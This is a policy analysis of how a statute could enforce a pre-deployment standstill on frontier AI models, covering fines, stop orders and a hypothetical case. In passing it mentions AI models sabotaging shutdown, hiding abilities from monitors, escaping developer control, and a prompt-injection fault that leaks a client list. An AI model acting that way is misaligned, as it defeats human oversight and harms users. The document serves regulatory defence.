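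Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require developers of general-purpose models to supply documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to evaluate it. The Act doesn't require developers to wait for a regulatory review before using these models, so the Commission would use those powers to check compliance with other duties. The voluntary American framework gives federal officials no equivalent right.

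An approval statute should therefore let the regulator demand logs, messages and computing records from the moment a model meets the threshold, whether or not the developer has applied for approval. This power should extend to cloud providers and early-access partners, whose records the developer doesn't control. Inspectors should also be able to arrive without notice, as they can at many food and drug factories. The developer should have to preserve its records from the start of training, because an order issued at the first inspection can't recover records that staff have already deleted.

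## Setting penalties and stop orders

Even when a regulator can detect early use, a developer may allow it if the likely fine is smaller than the gain. A drafter therefore has to base the penalty on the gain and set it higher to account for breaches that nobody discovers. Because fines come after a breach, the regulator needs a separate power to stop a model that people are still using.

### The deterrence condition

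Suppose a developer cares only about money. It gains G by starting early, and the regulator has probability p of discovering the breach and imposing a penalty of F. The expected penalty is p × F, which deters the developer only if it is at least G. The smallest penalty that deters is therefore G ÷ p.

In a hypothetical case, a developer starts selling a model 30 days before clearance and earns $20 million a day, for a gain of $600 million. If the chance of detection is 50 per cent, the penalty has to reach $1.2 billion to offset the gain on average. With a fine of only $600 million, starting early would still earn the developer $300 million on average, because it would expect to pay the fine only half the time.

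Better detection lowers the fine needed to deter a violation. In the example, the required fine falls to about $667 million if the chance of detection is 90 per cent and rises to $6 billion if it is 10 per cent. Log checks and on-site evaluators are therefore worth paying for, since a court may be reluctant to impose a $6 billion fine and a young company may be unable to pay it. The statute can also require the developer to surrender what it earned, as Flakeboard did in addition to paying a civil penalty. Surrendering $600 million and paying a $600 million fine would meet the $1.2 billion condition.

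### Existing penalties applied to the example

The American penalty for breaching merger notification rules is far too small for a case like this. The maximum is $53,088 a day, according to Baker McKenzie's *2026 HSR notification thresholds announced* (2026). Agencies normally raise such penalties for inflation each year, but a government shutdown prevented officials from producing the price data for October 2025. Vought (2026) therefore told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts in a White House budget office memo, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. Over 30 days the maximum comes to about $1.6 million, which the model in the example earns in two hours. Epstein Becker Green put the largest payment so far for a breach at $12 million, which the model would earn in about 14 hours.

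| Rule | Penalty | Amount in the example | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| US merger waiting period | Up to $53,088 a day | About $1.6 million | Too small even if detection is certain |
| EU merger standstill | Up to 10 per cent of turnover | $730 million | 82 per cent |
| US export controls | Up to $374,474 per violation or twice the transaction's value | $1.2 billion if every sale counts | 50 per cent |
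| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million | $219 million | Too small even if detection is certain |
| California's SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million for one violation | Too small even if detection is certain |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | At least $1 million a day | At least $30 million | Depends on the fine imposed |

The turnover figures assume that the model is the developer's only product and earns the same amount every day, for a total of $7.3 billion a year. A company would need a turnover of $12 billion to face the full $1.2 billion penalty under the EU merger ceiling, and $40 billion to face it under the AI Act. A ceiling based on turnover has the advantage of growing with the company, but it is too low when a small company stands to gain a lot. A laboratory with $500 million in revenue would risk at most $50 million under the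 merger ceiling, even if early use helped it build a successor worth billions.

The penalties in the AI Act and SB 53 are for breaches of other duties, since neither law contains a standstill for these models. SB 53 fines companies for failures such as not publishing a required report or not following their own safety framework. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes closer, because it forbids deployment by a developer that has not complied with its testing program. Its penalty of $1 million a day is a minimum with no stated maximum, so a developer couldn't be sure the fine would be small. But a fine set at the minimum would recover only a twentieth of the gain.

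Of the six, only export control has a stated maximum that reaches $1.2 billion, because its maximum is a multiple of what the company sold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* lists the administrative maximum as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* confirms that the 2026 freeze on inflation adjustments also covers export penalties. A fine of twice the gain deters violations if the chance of detection is at least one in two.

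The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does sometimes impose the maximum penalty. In February 2026 Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million for unlawfully exporting chipmaking equipment to China. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) reports that this was the maximum, twice the value of the transactions. A $1.2 billion fine would still be more than three times the bureau's total civil and criminal penalties for 2025, which its *FY2025 BIS Annual Report* puts at about $324 million.

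Even so, an enforcement official quoted in Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* argued that the current maximum penalties are too low. The U.S. Senate's *ECRA Penalty Increase Act* would raise them to $1.2 million or four times the transaction's value, enough to deter violations if the chance of detection is 25 per cent.

Neither multiple helps much with staff use, because a developer doesn't sell the model to its own engineers. If the regulator treated each of 200 unauthorised accounts as one violation, the fixed export amount would total about $75 million.

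### What the calculation leaves out

The developer's gain is smaller than its revenue. If running the model costs 40 per cent of what it earns, the gain is $360 million and the necessary penalty falls to $720 million. Both fall further if some of the early customers would otherwise have paid for the developer's previous model.

Being first may be worth much more than 30 days of sales. Customers who build products around a model tend to stay with it, and using the model early in research can speed up development of the next one. If the next model arrives ten days sooner and earns $30 million a day, that adds $300 million to the gain. The regulator would have to estimate these gains from the developer's own forecasts, and the developer would dispute the estimates.

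One answer is to make delay part of the penalty. For each day of early use, the regulator could postpone clearance by two days. In the example, the developer would lose 60 days of sales, worth the same $1.2 billion, and nobody would have to prove what the model was worth. If staff were also barred from using the model during the delay, the developer would lose gains that never appear in its accounts. The main drawback is that customers, including defenders who may need the model, would lose access too, so the regulator would have to let them apply for exceptions. The delay would also have to cover any successor trained on the model's outputs, or the developer could release that instead.

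Companies and their managers also fear consequences other than fines. A developer that breaks a standstill may lose government contracts, and the same regulator will review its next application. Wilful export violations can bring up to 20 years in prison and $1 million in criminal fines, and the bureau can also bar a company from exporting. An executive who would accept an even chance of a fine for the company may not accept a small chance of prison. But prosecutors have to prove what that executive knew. A statute could make this easier by requiring a named executive to certify each month the list of people with access to the system.

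Some of these omissions would raise the figure and others would lower it, so $1.2 billion is only a rough estimate of the penalty such a case needs. A drafter would do better to set the statutory penalty at a multiple of the gain, or at a percentage of turnover where nobody can value the gain, than to fix a daily amount, because the gain from a successful model can grow to exceed it.

Discounts for companies that report themselves should not make starting early profitable. According to Mondaq, timely disclosure still earns meaningful credit in export cases. But if a developer could gain $600 million by starting early, then confess and pay $200 million, it would still profit by $400 million. The reduced fine should exceed the gain but be lower than the average penalty for staying silent. Suppose the full fine is $1.4 billion and the chance of detection is 50 per cent. A developer that stayed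 silent would pay $700 million on average. A reduced fine of $650 million would make reporting cheaper than staying silent, but would still leave the developer $50 million worse off than if it had waited.

Private lawsuits could add to the deterrent. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That would help the victims of an escaped model, but early use often injures nobody who could sue.

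### Four proposals for stopping a model

Four American proposals from 2026 would give the government some power to stop a model. None has become law.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill in September. Stan reported that it would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. The negotiators had not published any text. When the talks stalled, Everett and Gold reported that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election.

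On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, dates from July and is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The details below come from the July text, not Trahan's December revision, which Obernolte has not formally joined. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July.

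| Proposal | Who orders the stop | What they must establish | How the developer can respond | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate negotiators' draft | The government; details undecided | That the model is unsafe | Challenge in federal court | Reports mention only release |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, if Commerce asks | An imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Contest the case before any order | Unclear |
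| FRONTIER Act, July text | The commerce secretary | A similar risk, present or impending | Hearing inside Commerce, then court | Covered expressly |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary | That a serious incident has already happened | Petition to the secretary, or review by an appeals court | Probably covered for companies that also sell AI |

### Proof of danger and proof of a breach

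All four proposals require some showing of danger, and the bar is often high. In the US House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, the secretary must find a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several listed things, such as help someone make a weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's control. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, leaves out the words "single incident". Ten related attacks that each killed six people could count under that draft but might not under the FRONTIER Act.

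The U.S. House of Representatives text of the Kill Switch Act uses lower figures, but they apply only to harm that has already happened. The department can act once a model's unintended conduct has killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in economic damage. It can also act if the model has sabotaged a shutdown instruction, hidden its abilities or actions from a monitor, or pursued a goal that its developer did not intend. A laboratory result showing that the model could help someone build a weapon would not be enough for the department to act.

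A regulator enforcing a standstill shouldn't have to prove that the model is dangerous, because unapproved use is a breach either way. The regulator should need to show only that the law covers the model, that nobody has cleared it, and that people are using it for something other than the permitted testing. It might be able to prove this from an access log in an afternoon. If it had to prove imminent danger first, it would have to finish most of the safety review before it could enforce the standstill.

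Orders based on danger would still be needed for uses the law permits, such as testing, an approved trial or staff use after clearance. Published standards would also make these orders easier to justify, because it is easier to prove that a system failed a test than that it will cause a catastrophe. The coalition letter from ARI asked the Senate to have the government set binding standards of this kind rather than leave them to the companies.

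### Speed, appeal and Anthropic's draft

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, and it would bind the developer as soon as it was served. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent. The provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the secretary could not reissue it on the same facts. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and it could be renewed only on a new finding.

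The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide. The secretary would have to show adequate evidence, but would also choose the hearing officer. Until a final order replaced the provisional one, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to it. In the earlier example, a mistaken order lasting 45 days would cost the developer $900 million in sales before a judge could consider the evidence.

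The Kill Switch Act would let a company challenge an order more quickly. The company could petition the secretary within 48 hours. The secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. The order would stay in force during a petition to the secretary, which is sensible if a model is already out of control.

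*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that under Anthropic's draft, only a federal court could block or suspend a model, after hearing the Commerce Department's case. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, meet the same casualty and damage thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

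Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. They also objected that evaluators, who would have to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours, could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act includes the same 72-hour duty but would have the government license evaluators, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A stop order often depends on someone outside the company noticing the danger, so the objection about evaluators seems at least as serious as the one about courts.

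Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws, calling the wording "not precise enough". That change would not address the complaints about courts and evaluators. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the bill represented proposals it had already been advocating, but the bill matches them only loosely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a legislative proposal from the company in a June essay. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that posed "unacceptable risks", with protection against political favouritism. That standard is broader than one based on imminent risk, because a risk can be unacceptable long before it is imminent. Amodei's proposals in November returned to the broader standard and applied it to internal use.

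There is still a reasonable argument for involving a judge early. The Center for American Progress imagines a president blocking one company's model while clearing a competitor in which the president's family has invested. It also notes that the Defense Department has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. It proposes a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

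Federal judges can grant emergency orders within a day, so a court petition can be quick if the evidence is ready. Often it won't be, particularly if it is in the developer's logs. The regulator should therefore be able to stop use immediately for ten days, and then need a judge's approval to extend the stop. A mistaken stop would cost the developer in the example up to $200 million, which is still a lot but much less than under the FRONTIER Act. To rule on a stop for breaching the standstill, the judge would need little more than the access log and the record of clearances.

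### Reaching models inside the company

The FRONTIER Act is the clearest of the four about internal use. The secretary could suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model, either entirely or only for certain people, purposes or channels. An order could therefore close an API but let the engineers repairing the fault keep using the model. The export order of June 2026 made no such exception for Anthropic's foreign staff. An order under the Act would also bind affiliates and anyone else who knew of it and helped the developer break it, so a cloud company could not knowingly continue the restricted activity in the developer's place.

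An order would automatically cover modified versions of the model. It would also cover models trained in substantial part on the original model's outputs, but only those developed after the developer receives the order. If model A had already generated the training data for model B, the secretary would have to name B separately. A standstill rule should cover B from the day training on A's outputs began.

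The Kill Switch Act, which is harder to interpret, applies to companies that offer an AI system to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It defines the technology by the cost of the computing used to develop it, so an order could probably cover a qualifying company's unreleased models too. The bill would not apply to a developer that offered none of its models to outsiders. It also excludes incidents during "structured testing". OpenAI could have argued that this exclusion covered the Hugging Face attack because the attack began in a test, although the government could have answered that the test ended when the agents got out.

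A standstill law could borrow some practical requirements from the bill. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. The department would check compliance by audit or inspection. When writing its rules, it would also have to consider moving operations that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version.

Published accounts of Anthropic's draft don't make clear whether it covers internal use. Stanciuc describes a power to block "release or use", while Bloomberg mentions only release. The SAFE AI Act draft would instead let the Commerce Department's testing centre require meaningful human oversight and limits on how fast a developer's models gain capability. Hashim and colleagues think this could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

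The FRONTIER Act would also stop federal officials from citing an imminent catastrophic risk as a reason to use other powers against a model. The Commerce Department could no longer send an export letter for that reason, but it might still send one if it gave a different reason, such as espionage.

A stop order needs its own penalty, because a developer may be tempted to ignore it. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine is $10 million per violation for each day, half the example model's daily earnings. The Kill Switch Act's $20 million a day would only match those earnings. Defying an order is much easier to detect than secret early use, but even if detection were certain, the smaller fine alone wouldn't be enough. The FRONTIER Act would also require a court to order compliance once the government proved a violation, and anyone who wilfully broke the court's order could face up to ten years in prison.

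## A worked case from first staff use to clearance

In this hypothetical case, a developer finishes training model A and starts using it 20 days before applying for clearance on day 0. The regulator then has 60 days to decide. The statute covers model A, and the developer never asks for permission to use it early.

The developer's conduct looks very different under two possible rules. Until the regulator clears A, the strict rule forbids all use of it except evaluation. The lenient rule forbids only giving outsiders access without permission. Both rules apply once training ends, so the developer can't avoid them by filing late.

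| Day | Event | Strict rule | Lenient rule | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 400 employees start using A | Breach, except for the testers | Lawful | It can close accounts, but much of the finished work remains |
| 5 | A foreign contractor gets an account | Breach | Lawful if she counts as staff | It can close the account, but she keeps what she has learned |
| 12 | Thirty firms start a paid API trial | Breach | Breach | It can end access, but the firms keep the answers |
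| 20 | A's outputs go into training model B | Breach | Lawful | Only by retraining B |
| 35 | The regulator asks questions and the clock stops for 15 days | No new breach | No new breach | Nothing to undo |
| 50 | A safety fault leads to a partial hold | Mostly stops conduct that was already unlawful | Also restricts lawful staff use | The regulator can lift the hold |
| 75 | The regulator clears A with conditions | Earlier breaches remain | The earlier breach remains | Only if the regulator can revoke clearance |

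### Staff use before filing

Forty of the 400 employees only test A. The other 360 use it to write code for the company's products, which the strict rule forbids. Their breach starts on day −20. If the statute had imposed the standstill only "while review is pending", their use would have been lawful for the first 20 days.

EU merger law avoids this gap by requiring companies to notify a deal before implementing it and to wait for clearance before implementing it (the standstill). White & Case's *Gun-jumping in M&A* explains that a company that breaches the duty to notify automatically breaches the standstill too, but that a company can breach the standstill alone. If an AI statute also required developers to file before first use, the staff use would breach both duties. The contractor's access on day 5 would breach only the standstill, because the developer had filed by then.

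The access log may not show why staff used A, so the regulator could compare it with the company's code records. If a patch that A wrote on day −15 is now in a product the company sells, the engineer was using A for more than testing.

The developer could close the 360 accounts in an afternoon, but A's changes would remain in its software. If each of those employees accepts one change a day, the software will contain 7,200 of them by the day of filing and 34,200 by day 75. The developer can find these changes only if it has labelled them, and by then its engineers will have built other work on top of them.

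### The contractor

The contractor is a Brazilian engineer who lives in Oregon on a work visa and keeps the company's servers running. On day 5 she gets an account on A to help with that job. Her login also opens a folder containing A's source code, which she first reads on day 9.

Under the strict rule, the account becomes unlawful once she uses it for maintenance, and this would be true even if she were American. Her access would be lawful if she used A only to test it.

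The lenient rule is harder to apply to her because a staffing agency employs her. A better test than contractor status is whose work the person does with the model. She works on the developer's own servers, under its direction, so she should count as staff. If every contractor counted as an outsider, the developer would need permission for people who work beside its employees every day, but if every contractor counted as staff, it could give the staff of all thirty trial firms access without permission by signing contractor agreements with them.

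Neither rule settles the separate question of export law. If the source code needs a licence before a Brazilian can see it, the deemed export probably takes place on day 9, because being able to open a folder is not in itself a release. The regulator would need the folder's log and her immigration papers, which matter little under the other two rules.

Her account on A, however, might require a licence. Mayer Brown warns that the government's June 2026 letter to Anthropic, read broadly, could require a developer to get a licence for foreign staff who merely maintain AI infrastructure. Even the later exemption might not have helped someone in her position, because the wording Axios quotes covers Anthropic's "foreign national employees" and doesn't mention contractors.

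The developer can close her account and change the keys to the folder, but it can't make her forget the code and may not be able to recover any copy she downloaded.

### The paid trial

The API trial breaches both rules. It breaches the lenient rule, which forbids access, as soon as the accounts open on day 12. It then breaches the strict rule, which forbids use, when a firm sends the first request for its own business. The two breaches may be only a few minutes apart, but the distinction would matter if a firm opened an account and never used it.

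Payment is good evidence, although neither offence requires it. A firm that pays full price for answers and passes them to its customers will struggle to argue that it was only evaluating the model. The contracts, invoices and request logs should be enough to prove the breach, and the thirty firms' own copies can fill any gaps in the developer's records.

The developer could have applied on day 0 for permission to run a trial with a cap on users, a price limited to direct costs and a fixed end date. Without that permission, even a well-run trial is unlawful under the lenient rule.

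Closing the accounts ends the access but doesn't recover the answers already given. If each firm sends 2,000 requests a day, A will have answered 2.28 million by day 50. Some of those answers will be in contracts and software that the firms have already delivered to their customers.

### Training the successor

On day 20 the developer adds A's outputs to the data it is using to train model B. The strict rule forbids this even if the outputs came from tests, because the exception covers only evaluation. The lenient rule allows it because no outsider has access to A.

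The regulator would need a list of the files used in each of B's training runs and a record of where each file came from. If the developer hasn't kept these, A's logs may help. An internal account that collected five million answers from A overnight was probably gathering training data, and the regulator could then trace where those answers went.

If the developer saved a copy of B on day 20, it can undo the training by going back to that copy and continuing with other data. If training costs $1 million a day, going back on day 21 wastes $1 million, but going back on day 75 wastes $55 million. Without an earlier copy, the developer has to start again. A regulator that suspects this kind of breach should therefore order the developer to preserve old copies before investigating anything else.

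### The questions and the clock

On day 35, with 25 of its 60 review days left, the regulator asks for a list of everyone with access to A and for the results of some missing tests. The clock stops until the developer replies on day 50, so the review period now ends on day 75.

The standstill continues while the clock is stopped. A developer that counted the paused days would think the standstill ended on day 60, and under a default clearance rule it might open the API to everyone. The regulator should confirm the new date in writing when it stops the clock and again when it restarts it.

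The length of the pause depends on the drafting. Under the earlier proposal, the developer would have three days to answer, and only delay beyond that would extend the deadline, so a reply that took 15 days would move the deadline to day 72.

A pause also costs a compliant developer 15 days of sales, while the developer in this case keeps collecting payments from its thirty customers. It therefore has little reason to reply quickly, especially if the reply will reveal the trial. The regulator should be able to require developers to provide the list of users within a day or two, and keep the longer deadline for technical questions.

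### The partial hold

The reply on day 50 reveals the API trial and a serious fault in A. The system sometimes follows instructions hidden in documents it is asked to read, and a stranger has used this to obtain one firm's client list. The regulator ends the trial and stops staff from giving A any document from outside the company, except in tests. Engineers can keep working on a repair.

Under the strict rule, the hold mostly repeats existing prohibitions. The developer may treat it as permission for whatever it leaves out, such as coding by the 360 employees, so the hold should state that it authorises nothing. The regulator should separately order an end to all the unlawful use.

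Under the lenient rule, the hold has a greater effect, because the staff were using A lawfully until it was imposed. But a developer could argue that a regulator with power only over outside access can't restrict what employees do with their own documents. Illumina escaped its fine because the Commission had no jurisdiction over its merger, so a lenient statute should expressly allow the regulator to impose holds on internal use.

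The evidence for the hold is the incident report, the relevant requests and a test in which the regulator reproduces the fault. The regulator may not have to prove the fault before stopping the trial, because the trial was already unlawful. The FDA says in its guidance on misconduct by people who run drug trials that its other enforcement actions may be too slow to protect participants. A full or partial hold may therefore be appropriate if the misconduct threatens their safety. The agency can also put the same person's other trials on hold. An AI regulator could similarly stop the trial at once and decide the penalty later.

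### Clearance on day 75

The regulator spends the final 25 days of the review testing the repaired version of A and clears that version on the last day. It has to decide expressly because a hold is in force. The developer must limit the API to approved firms at first and may not use B until B has had its own review.

The condition on B fits the strict rule, under which B would need clearance anyway. Under the lenient rule, staff could otherwise use B freely, so the condition is valid only if the statute lets the regulator attach conditions on internal use to an approval for outside access.

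Clearance does not excuse the earlier conduct. Altice paid its fines although the Commission had approved its merger, and Intevac's eventual licence did not cover the earlier releases. If the developer continued everything that the hold did not restrict, it is responsible under the strict rule for 95 days of staff use, 70 days of the contractor's access, 38 days of the paid trial and 55 days of training B, and under the lenient rule only for the 38-day trial.

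Those totals could affect the fine. Collins notes that in EU merger cases, the size of the fine depends partly on the extent and duration of early implementation, and that the Commission generally has five years to impose it. Under a similar time limit for AI, the developer could still be fined if an auditor found the training records a year later.

### Three analogies, different answers

Merger control, clinical trials and deemed exports agree that later permission doesn't excuse an earlier breach. They differ on most of the other events.

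| Event | Merger control | Clinical trials | Deemed exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use before filing | Breach if the statute covers staff use | Breach, because nobody may receive the product yet | No breach for US citizens and permanent residents |
| Contractor's access | Breach on day 5 if she counts as an outsider | Breach unless an authorised plan includes her | Breach on day 9 if the code needs a licence |
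| Paid API trial | Breach, whether or not the firms pay | Breach, with separate limits on charging | Probably none under the older cloud opinions; possible under the June 2026 theory if users are foreign |
| Training B on A's outputs | Unclear, because it does not help bring A into use | None until someone receives B | None unless a foreign person sees controlled technology |
| Questions on day 35 | Can stop the clock in some cases | Do not stop the clock | Access waits for the licence, however long that takes |

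The contractor's case shows why a drafter can't simply combine the three areas of law. Under merger reasoning, it is enough that an outsider has an open account, whereas export law usually requires the person to have seen something. Under drug law, the answer depends on whether the plan allowed for her, and her nationality is irrelevant.

Training B is more troubling because it is the hardest step to reverse, yet none of the three bodies of law clearly forbids it. Under the contribution test from *Ernst & Young*, it may not count as early implementation, since it doesn't help transfer A to anyone. A drug company can likewise use what it learned in one trial to design another drug, provided it seeks permission before giving the new drug to people. All three bodies of law mainly regulate transfers of businesses, drugs or technical knowledge to others. A developer that uses A to train B transfers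 nothing, so an AI statute has to name that use.

### Settling the disagreement

The two rules give different results for the 360 employees and for training B, and possibly for the contractor, depending on who counts as an outsider. The drafter first has to decide whether approval is meant to control risks inside the company. If it is, the lenient rule fails, because the developer can use A at full scale for 95 days without asking anyone. If approval is meant only to protect customers and the public from a premature release, the strict rule would forbid a lot of ordinary work for little benefit.

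The strict rule can also allow access that the lenient rule would block. Suppose one of the thirty firms were a security company that only attacked A and reported its weaknesses. The strict rule would give it access without permission because it was evaluating the model, whereas the lenient rule would make it wait until the regulator agreed. Neither result seems right, so the drafter could give outside testers a standing permission if they meet published security conditions and the developer notifies the regulator before they start.

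The drafter also has to choose between forbidding access and forbidding use. If the rule forbids access, any outsider without permission, and any employee who isn't on a list of permitted testers, could breach it just by having an open account. The regulator would then need to investigate what people did with A only if a tester appeared to be doing ordinary work.

Even a lenient statute needs a separate rule for training B. A legislature may reasonably let employees write code with an unreviewed model, but it has much less reason to let that model shape the next one before the review ends. By day 75, a refusal could mean throwing away 55 days of training, so the regulator would be under pressure not to refuse. A lenient rule with a ban on training successors would leave most staff use alone and still protect the decision that is hardest to reverse.
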